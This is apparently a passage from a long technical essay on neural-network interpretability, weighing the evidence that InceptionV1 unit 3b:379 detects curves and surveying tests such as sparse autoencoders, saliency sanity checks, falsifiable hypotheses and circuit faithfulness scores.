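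The two numbers can both look right because monarchs are so rare. Suppose a unit responds to 95 percent of the monarchs and only 10 percent of everything else. It then responds to 1,179 monarchs and about 72,000 other photographs, so 98 percent of the photographs it responds to are not monarchs. This measure is a harsh test for any unit that detects something rare, because the unit must be almost perfect to do well. The failure at the strict end is harder to excuse. For the best unit in the network, also a monarch unit, only 8 percent of monarchs produced a stronger response than every other photograph did.

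The team also looked at three units that *Network Dissection* had ranked as the best bus detectors in their networks. *Network Dissection* (2017) compares where a unit is active with where people have marked an object. The unit's score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, and a unit gets a label if it scores above 0.04. For example, if both areas are 1,000 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/1,920, or just over 0.04, which is enough. One of the three units came from a network of the same design as InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet, and none of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed a bus.

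Gale's team then tested visualizations of about 3,300 AlexNet units. They generated 100 optimised images for each unit, using a second model trained on photographs to keep the images realistic, and asked five or six people whether each set had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of the viewers agreed that there was one for 59 percent of the output units, and for 4.3 and 3.1 percent of the units in the two hidden layers they tested.

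This can't show that hidden units are meaningless, because the pictures may be at fault. Clear pictures weren't reliable either. Everyone who saw the images for unit 183 in the last convolutional layer saw an object and labelled it as dogs, and the photograph that activated the unit most was of a retriever. But the unit's highest selectivity score was for computer monitors.

The study corrects labels that name a whole class of object, but it provides little evidence about detectors of curves, snouts or fur. Participants were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a perfect set of curves would have counted as a failure. The measurements with photographs used ImageNet's own classes, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. A flawless detector of dogs' heads would respond to all of these breeds and score very poorly as a detector of any one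 of them.

Its lesson about evidence does carry over. Of the top 60 photographs for unit 1199, 98 percent showed monarchs, but the label still described the unit's behaviour across the dataset poorly. Gale and colleagues think the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. A label based on nine top photographs and a visualization could be wrong in the same way, and more top photographs wouldn't reveal the error.

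The curve-detector study avoided this problem by sampling photographs from every level of activation. Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably be called a detector if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Unit 3b:379 might not pass this test either, since most of the photographs labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. The circuits researchers used "detector" for a unit whose strong responses reliably indicate a curve, so part of the disagreement is about the meaning of the word.

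### What a sparse autoencoder finds among the curves

For curves we can also ask whether the team drew the lines between units in the right places. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers that the catalogue covers. Each one approximates a layer's list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

where b is a constant, d_i is a direction (a fixed combination of units) and f_i(x) says how strongly feature i is present. Training penalises the total of the f_i, so that only a few are active at once. In 3b, Gorton used only the branch that contains the curve detectors, and gave the autoencoder eight times as many features as the branch has units.

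The autoencoder was trained without information about which units the circuits team had named. Some of its features still closely matched the known curve detectors when Gorton tested them with drawn curves. This is strong independent support for those units, because neither the training nor the drawn curves involve an optimised image.

Other features filled gaps between the orientations, which corrects the claim about the family. The network represents curves at orientations that no single unit prefers, so even a careful catalogue of units would miss them.

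Gorton also found that one of the double curve detectors split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Suspecting that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double feature grew weaker and the two single ones grew stronger. This is suggestive, but the penalty favours descriptions that use few features, and describing a curve with one single-curve feature incurs a smaller penalty than using a single and a double one together. Showing that the network itself treats the two orientations separately would require finding later units that use one without the other.

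The evidence for other families is more mixed. A unit in 3b that responds to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. A second-layer unit left unclassified in the catalogue contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. These are useful corrections if the new labels are right. But Gorton assigned those labels mainly from dataset exemplars and feature visualizations, and used drawn stimuli only for the curves. A critic of a boundary unit's original label can therefore make nearly the same complaint about the new one. Gorton sampled photographs from weak to strong activation, which helps, and calls the work a "very early report" that gives examples without defending the trend systematically.

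### Neurons compared with other directions

Gorton's features are combinations of units. If combinations are generally better features than single units, many of the catalogue's labels might accurately describe single units when they should describe combinations.

Single units have at least some special status in vision networks. *Network Dissection* tested this by rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces its 256 units with 256 mixtures of them that carry the same information. If the original units were no more meaningful than the mixtures, the method should have matched about as many distinct concepts after the rotation as before. It matched fewer, and the number fell further with larger rotations. The 0.04 threshold is loose, but it was the same before and after the rotation, so it can't easily explain the drop. The test also didn't use any optimised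 images. In BERT, by contrast, people found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons.

Beating a random mixture is an easy test to pass, though. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with learned dictionaries, which are sets of directions found by methods such as sparse autoencoders. People found the dictionary features in convolutional networks easier to interpret, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Colin and colleagues later added that superposition affects some models more than others, so comparing models by their neurons can hide real differences between them.

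The comparison used a task much like the Tübingen one, so people may have reached some answers by elimination. This would affect the result if the contrasting images for dictionary features were easier to rule out. It seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it makes the exact size of that difference uncertain.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion about AlexNet with a simpler alternative, principal components, which are the combinations of units along which a layer's activations vary most. Neurons did worse than principal components on two measures of completeness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does) and in a study with users. No other set of the same number of directions can capture more of the variation, which gives principal components a built-in advantage on completeness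 but not in the user study.

These studies replace neurons with features as the thing to explain, at least in the later layers of older convolutional networks. This does little to weaken the case for curve detectors. If the best available dictionary contains features that closely match the known curve units, switching from units to features barely changes those labels. The switch mainly weakens claims about deeper units, which already had the least evidence apart from feature visualizations.

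### The return to neurons in 2026

Cammarata, who helped build the case for curve detectors, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the classic examples of neurons with unrelated meanings. The essay comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and is presented as informal and a working hypothesis.

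When the circuits team first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost no units they could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary design problems that made the later layers mix features together, and to weak tools that made the mixing look worse than it was. He updated the design and retrained the network, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the units in the last layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser units, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate units for particular kinds of car.

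This is encouraging for the general claim that networks are made of parts people can understand. It doesn't support any label in the original network, because the retrained one has different weights and units. If anything, it supports the suspicion that the original's later layers were messy, which fits the finding that dictionaries outperform neurons by a wider margin in deeper layers. The 99 percent figure also depends on how someone judges whether a unit is easy to interpret. If the judge relies on visualizations and the photographs that activate the unit most, the retrained network has the same problem as the original.

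Cammarata also takes back a famous circuit from "Zoom In". The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog units, storing it for later layers to recover. He now says that nothing in the later layers uses that combination. His argument is based on weights, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the pictures. The reversal also shows that the circuits team could misread weights as well as pictures.

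The essay's best-known figure comes from preliminary checks of a language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of its "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative values count separately.) In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The 90 percent estimate depends on how weak an activation one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages. Whether that counts as a second job is much the same question as whether a curve detector's weak response to angles makes it impure.

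Other researchers were less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, paraphrases several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

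There is more systematic evidence for language models, some of it about how few neurons matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In one test, they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 percent.

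inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or piece of a word, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A short list of active neurons makes a network easier to study, but it doesn't show that the label on any of them is right.

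The most useful idea for vision is to examine what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

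They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. That probably doesn't carry over to InceptionV1, because neurons in every layer of the language models they studied add their outputs to one running total, whereas each layer of InceptionV1 computes a new set of channels from the previous layer's. The 1 percent figure doesn't carry over either, since nobody measured it on images. Even in language models, the result doesn't justify labels of the form "this neuron detects X", because a neuron can add one concept while responding to several unrelated things.

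The question of how a unit affects the network's output also applies beyond curve detectors. Feature visualizations and exemplars show only what excites a unit. In InceptionV1, a unit sends its activation to later units through fixed weights, so unit 4e:55 sends the same signal whether a cat or a car excited it. Researchers could ask how that signal affects the network's scores for cats and cars, and could remove the unit to check.

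According to the news summary, Cammarata has a simpler explanation for this unit, which is that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the standard example of a polysemantic unit isn't polysemantic, and the visualizations of cats, foxes and cars misled people into seeing several features where there was one. The methods from the curve study could test this. A program could draw bare V shapes at different angles and widths, and someone could edit the V out of photographs of cats and cars. If the drawings excite the unit strongly and the edited photographs don't, Cammarata is right, but if the cats still excite it without the V, the unit should still be called polysemantic.

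## What standard should a visual explanation meet?

Cammarata's claim that unit 4e:55 responds to a V shape may be wrong, but everyone can agree beforehand on which results would disprove it. This is true of few labels in the catalogue of early units, because nobody wrote down what behavior would show that a label was mistaken.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, wanted this to become a normal requirement. They thought researchers trusted their intuitions too readily, and that pictures made the problem worse because a vivid image makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate. They advised researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

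Other researchers have proposed further requirements. The claim that 3b:379 detects curves is a good test of them because 3b:379 is the best-documented unit in the network. If the claim fails a requirement, either the requirement is too strict or the claim is too strong.

### Stating a claim that could fail

The prediction that an image optimised for 3b:379 will contain a curve could fail, but Leavitt and Morcos consider predictions of this kind weak, because confirming one establishes only that an image with some property exists. They also list three assumptions that such an image encourages: that it represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a definite part of the network's task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

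They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár to show how the assumption about the unit's behaviour can fail. Imagine a unit that responds to random noise, with the activation

a(x) = C − ½ Σ xᵢ²

where xᵢ is how far each pixel value lies from mid-grey and C is a constant. This is the logarithm of how probable the image is as Gaussian noise. The activation is highest when every xᵢ is 0, so the optimised image is a plain grey square. Real noise looks nothing like that. If the values typically deviate by 1, the sum for an image of InceptionV1's size is around 150,528, and it would be 0 only if every value landed on grey at once. A researcher who saw only the optimised image would call the unit a grey detector.

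Leavitt and Morcos then show how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps. They begin with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network", which can't be tested because nobody has defined "foundation". "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some proves little. "Removing them should lower accuracy" is better because it makes a causal claim. Their strongest version predicts that removing a curve-selective neuron will lower accuracy on images of round objects, and that the more selective the neuron is, the larger the drop will be. They also give the alternative hypothesis that the network relies more on combinations of units, in which case removing a curve direction that spans several units should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

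The claim "3b:379 detects curves" is hard to disprove, because a defender can dismiss a response to a straight edge as a by-product and a failure to respond to a curve as an exception. A more testable claim is that a drawn curve at the preferred orientation excites the unit more than any drawn angle or straight edge does. The curve-detector study in effect tested this, and the strongest activation rose each time the team made the angle rounder. Leavitt and Morcos cite "Zoom In" among works whose claims rest solely on visualization or other qualitative properties. That description is unfair to the paper's case for curve detectors, though it fits many of the labels the program assigned more quickly.

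### Checking that the picture depends on the network

Even a clear claim is in trouble if the evidence for it would look the same whatever the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this problem. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient. For a model that computes

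f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. A map that stays the same when the weights change contains no information about them.

In one test, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. A useful method should produce a clearly different map in both cases. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

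A method has to pass such tests, but passing doesn't show that its explanations are correct. A program that used the network's weights to generate a random pattern would pass both tests without explaining anything about the network. Researchers can also modify a method until it passes, as *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) demonstrates.

The same idea applies to the visualization of 3b:379, except that scrambling the layers after 3b can't affect the picture, because the unit's activation doesn't depend on them. Scrambling the earlier layers should make the curve disappear. If it didn't, the curve would have to come from the visualization method, which seems unlikely because the same method produces fur for one unit and snouts for another.

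The attribution pictures are more open to doubt. Adebayo and colleagues found that when a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the input tends to dominate the result. When they ignored the signs, a bird was still visible after they had scrambled several blocks of the network, though with the signs kept, the ranking of the pixels stopped resembling the original almost at once. The curve-detector team's attribution pictures also multiply weights by activations and ignore the signs. Suppose a contour in a photograph raises the activations of some 3a units to 9 while the rest are at 1. Even with shuffled weights, many of the largest products would come from the contour. A picture could then show a subtle curve just because the photograph contains one, whatever 3b:379 detects. A sceptic could check this by shuffling the unit's incoming weights and drawing the pictures again.

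Experiments without optimised images need a similar check. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for chance results, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar cases in AI, where methods found plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

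A test for curve tuning that wrongly passed 5 percent of layer 3b's 480 channels would pass about 24 of them even if none detected curves, and the curve family has only ten. Dividing the 5 percent by 480 gives a safer threshold of about one in 10,000. A better check would be to run the whole search on an untrained copy of InceptionV1 and compare its ten best channels with the ten in the trained model. A few random channels might well prefer some orientation, but it would be much more surprising to find ten that respond in turn as a curve rotates through a full circle.

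*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such comparisons "a low bar". They can rule out chance, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that fit the same measurements, such as that a neuron detects curves or that it detects the shaded rims of solid objects.

### Predicting the weak responses too

A good description should let someone predict the unit's activation on images that weren't used to produce the description. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, require interpretations to be predictive, falsifiable and reproducible. They imagine a translation model whose training data mentions only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that responds to "doctor" and one that responds to "male" would behave identically on that data, so telling them apart would require sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors. Clocks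 raise the same problem for unit 3b:379.

The forced-choice experiments tested prediction only at the extremes, and it's surprisingly easy to get a good score over the whole range without understanding much. Unit 3b:379 is silent in 89 percent of cases, so anyone who always predicts silence will be right 89 percent of the time. A common alternative is

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

where a is the actual activation, â is the prediction and ā is the average. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

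This measure can also hide the weak responses. Imagine 1,000 image patches, of which 890 leave a unit silent, 100 excite it at 50 and 10 excite it at 500. Someone predicts the ten strong responses perfectly and predicts zero for everything else. The average activation is 10, so

R² = 1 − 250,000 / 2,650,000 ≈ 0.91

The predictions missed every weak response, and these supply half of the unit's total output, yet the overall score looks excellent. Since the doubts about 3b:379 concern weak responses, a study should report a separate score for each band of activation.

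Some recent work does check descriptions on new images. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe a system that writes a description of a neuron and then tests it. The system keeps only neurons whose strong activations stand well above their median. It groups each neuron's top 20 images and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose phrases for each group. An image generator then draws new pictures from each phrase, and the system calculates the activation rate:

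AR = (number of generated images with a(x) > T) / (number of generated images)

T is set so that only 1 percent of the original images exceed it, so an irrelevant description should have a rate of around 1 percent. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the system proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". It rejected the beard description because its pictures had a rate of 26 percent, compared with 98 percent for the coat pictures.

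On a ResNet-50 network, the average rate was 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the system discards every description that scores below its initial average and then recalculates the average. Without the verification step, the rate was 73 percent, a fairer comparison, though it still leaves out the neurons the system rejected at the start. The method also depends on which images the generator can produce. For a network trained on satellite images, which look quite different from the generated ones, the rate was 75 percent.

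For 3b:379, a drawing program would work better than an image generator, which might struggle to place a curve at an exact angle. But a high activation rate would show only that curves excite the unit, since a unit that responded to every edge at that angle could score just as well. The researcher should also calculate the rate for rival descriptions, such as "straight edge at this angle" and "curve facing the other way". If curves scored 90 percent and straight edges 85 percent, "curve detector" would be a poor name for the unit.

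### Changing the image or the unit

Activation rates come from whole new images, which may differ in many ways. A stricter experiment predicts the effect of changing one thing. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, published two years before the curve-detector study, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) applied this approach from neuroscience to single units in an image classifier. They found many units that preferred boundaries of a certain curvature and kept that preference when the shape moved.

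The drawn curves already meet this standard for drawings. Photographs are harder to edit cleanly, because the plain squares used in the occlusion experiment add edges and corners. For a different purpose, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used photographs in which software had replaced the main object with plausible background. The same method could remove the rim or the numerals from a photograph of a clock, which would test the causal claim more cleanly.

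The other option is to change the unit. None of the seven arguments in "Zoom In" involves removing a curve detector and measuring the damage, a test that Leavitt and Morcos's strongest hypothesis requires. The result might be hard to interpret, though. They point out that the network was trained with the unit present, so removing it can't show whether the network could have learned to do without it. Neighbouring curve detectors and double curve detectors may also carry some of the same information, so a small loss of accuracy wouldn't show that 3b:379 has no role.

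Leavitt and Morcos are sceptical about single neurons. In earlier work they penalised networks during training for having class-selective neurons, which respond very differently to different categories. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. That is evidence against treating "monarch butterfly neurons" as essential, but it has little bearing on curve detectors, because curves appear in hundreds of categories and a good curve detector needn't be class-selective.

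A large loss of accuracy would be ambiguous too. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, meaning what it does. They warn against confusing the two, citing experiments on zebra finches. The birds' singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so the immediate effect exaggerated the region's own contribution.

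Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where an effect should appear and what should stay the same. For the curve detector 3b:379, we might predict that removing it weakens a later circle unit's response to arcs at one orientation but doesn't change its response to the opposite arcs. Much of this follows from the weights. If the connection has a weight of 0.5 and the curve detector's activation is 400, removing the detector lowers the circle unit's total input by 200. The experiment would show whether this difference affects the network's final answer or whether other units compensate for it.

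Specific predictions of this kind have succeeded in other networks. Ji and colleagues found a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and removing it reduced accuracy mainly on members of the cat family. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that a network recognised freight cars partly by their graffiti. Across seven categories with misleading cues like this, removing the feature for the cue made the network better at telling real members of the category from images that contained only the cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. If the graffiti feature had been mislabelled, removing it would probably not have produced such a specific improvement.

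Lee and colleagues explain that such experiments often give less clear results. Changing one feature may alter several behaviours, the same change may work on some inputs and fail on similar ones, and different features may produce the same effect.

### Scoring a whole circuit

Most recent work applies these standards to circuits, and the scores can be adapted to a single unit. The vision-transformer team defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

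f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is the output to be explained, such as the score for a category. G is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component in question switched off. The team switches a component off by setting it to its median value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the output. Completeness is the same fraction calculated for everything outside the circuit. It should be near 0, because removing the circuit should remove most of the output. The team reports 1 minus this value, so higher is better. Their third measure, causality, is the average relative drop in the activations of later components when the team switches off earlier ones in the circuit.

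Their scores for one vision transformer, in percent and averaged over circuits of different sizes, were as follows. Features here come from sparse autoencoders.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen features | 30.2 | 78.1 | 35.6 |
| Best circuit of features | 94.1 | 99.6 | 54.5 |
| Best circuit of neurons | 61.4 | 94.2 | not measured |

A completeness score of 99.6 is less impressive than it sounds, because switching off features at random already gives 78.1. The faithfulness score is more convincing because the random circuits score very badly on it.

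The team also set m to the activation of a single feature and traced how the transformer detects curves. Contrast features feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1. Someone could do the same for 3b:379 to measure how much the many small weights matter. Here m would be the unit's total before the network replaces negative values with zero, and C would contain only the 3a units whose role the team understands. As an invented example, suppose a photograph of a curve gives a total of 400 with all inputs present, −200 with none and 340 with C alone. The faithfulness is (340 + 200) / (400 + 200), or 0.9. For a photograph in which the labeller saw no curve, the totals might be 100, −200 and −140, which gives 60/300, or 0.2. The known circuit would then explain the strong response well and the weak response badly. An average over all photographs would hide this difference,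 just as R² did.

A faithful circuit also needn't be the only one. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if using it alone costs no more than a small amount of performance:

M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

where M(E) is performance with all the network's connections and M(E_C) is performance with only those in the circuit. In one vision transformer, they kept fewer than 10 percent of the connections and still got nearly perfect accuracy on the chosen category. Their circuits were about ten times smaller than equally accurate ones from earlier methods. But when they repeated the search with different photographs of the same category, they got different circuits. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either, and it came to between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections with an overlap of 0.6 have 75 in common. Żukowska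 and colleagues think the network really does contain several routes to the same answer. If so, "the circuit for corgis" is a misleading phrase.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tackled this instability directly. Their program deletes each example image with probability p, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It accepts a component only if the component turns up in more than a fraction τ of the searches. The decision is then guaranteed, with 99.9 percent confidence, to survive any r additions, deletions or replacements of images, where

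r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. Covering five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89 percent of the images each time, which works only with a large collection.

A ResNet-101 network correctly labelled 95 percent of ImageNet photographs of a category when it used only the certified circuit for that category, compared with 83 percent for ordinary circuits and 78 percent for the whole network. On a harder collection, ImageNet-A, the certified circuits scored 94 percent and the whole network 7 percent. The circuits' high scores can be misleading because each circuit was tested only on images of its own category. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100 percent on crocodiles. The gap on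 ImageNet-A also shows that the certified circuits don't reproduce what the whole network does there. Anani and colleagues warn readers not to assume that a certified explanation is complete.

The resampling would still be useful for 3b:379. A researcher could rank the 3a units by how much they contribute to its response in a set of photographs, then delete photographs at random and rank the units again. A unit that ranked high only when many clocks were present would drop out of the top ranks.

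Any such score should also be tried on a case with a known answer. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies tests of preserved behaviour, localisation and minimal size to six circuits in language models. The hand-built circuits came close to the ideal, and those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. The curve-detector team already has a suitable control in the curve detectors that Olah and Cammarata built by hand, which should pass any good test.

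### Whether it is too early for strict tests

The circuits researchers had reasons for not starting with scores like these. "Zoom In" opens with moments when a new instrument let scientists see the world in more detail, and Olah and colleagues want interpretability to develop like a natural science. A newsletter item, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, quotes their account of two rival proposals, which would judge the field's work by a benchmark for interpretability methods or by studies of how well the methods serve users. Evan Hubinger, who summarised the essay on its release, described Olah's view as putting understanding first and praised the essay for concrete, testable claims that a field might build on. In the introduction to the Circuits thread, the series that includes the curve articles, the researchers ask readers to treat its contents as "early stage exploratory research".

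There is a good argument for this approach. Nobody expected high-low frequency detectors, so nobody could have proposed a test for them before looking. Requiring a hypothesis with every picture would have made them harder to find. Scores can also reward the wrong thing. In the recent papers, discarding the worst descriptions raises the average activation rate, and a circuit can score higher than the network it is supposed to explain. A young field that focused on raising such scores could easily neglect whether its claims were true.

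Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential and accept that a picture may supply a hypothesis for other methods to test. Geirhos and colleagues later gave similar advice, to use visualizations to explore but not to confirm. Leavitt and Morcos object that the testing often never happens. They cite saliency maps as a warning, because researchers had applied them to medical images before anyone noticed that some barely depended on the network.

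The difficulty of an experiment is also a weaker excuse here than in biology. A neuroscientist can't randomise a brain's connections and run the experiment again, but anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can easily do the equivalent. The history of neuroscience gives some support to both sides. According to Hu and colleagues, the discovery of cells that respond to faces or oriented bars was real progress, but researchers then spent decades working out what those cells did and didn't explain.

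When to test an explanation should depend on what someone wants to claim. A guess in a catalogue needs very little support as long as readers can see that it's a guess. The guess becomes a problem when other people build on it as though it had been tested.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The evidence needed to support "3b:379 detects curves" depends on whether the sentence is meant as a note for people browsing the network, a statement about every image that could excite the unit, or something in between.

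| Use of the claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | Position of 3b:379 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for browsing | This is a good place to look for curve detection | A visualization and some photographs, with a note that the label is provisional | Meets it |
| Typical behaviour | Strong responses to photographs usually mean a curve at this orientation, and weaker ones mean less perfect curves | Predictions for new photographs from every band of activation, made without seeing the activations and compared with a rival description | Good for strong responses, doubtful for weak ones, and dependent on one labeller |
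| Cause | The curve itself makes the unit fire | Images that differ only in the curve, including edited photographs | Meets it for drawings, but not yet for photographs |
| Exclusivity | Nothing else excites the unit | A wide search for exceptions at every level of activation, and an account of the smaller weights | Does not meet it |

To show that the network uses the unit to recognise round objects, researchers would need another kind of evidence, which they could get by predicting what removing the unit would change and then removing it. They could show this without finding out whether anything else excites the unit.

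Labels used for browsing should stay easy to assign. If researchers had needed edited photographs and blinded labellers before writing "curve?" beside a unit, the catalogue would not exist. It would help more if each entry listed the checks its label had passed.

For typical behaviour, the gap is small and easy to close with a blind test in which strangers predict the unit's responses from competing descriptions. How closely they agreed with one another would also show how much of the existing result depends on Cammarata's judgement.

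No finite number of successes can prove exclusivity, however, and taken literally it's probably false. The nearly unrecognisable images that Borowski and colleagues made excited other units strongly, and there is no obvious reason why similar images couldn't excite 3b:379. A defensible claim would only put an upper limit on exceptions within a stated collection of photographs.

Feature visualization is more useful here than its critics might expect, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of exclusivity. An optimiser could search for images that excite 3b:379 while it holds down the 3a units that detect curves and lines:

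x* = arg max [ a(x) − λ c(x) ]

where a(x) is the activation of 3b:379, c(x) is the combined activation of those 3a units, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises them. If the result were a recognisable texture, researchers could look for the same texture in photographs and see whether it excites the unit there too. If the search found only static, the claim would have survived one more attempt to refute it, but a second function could still turn up in photographs.
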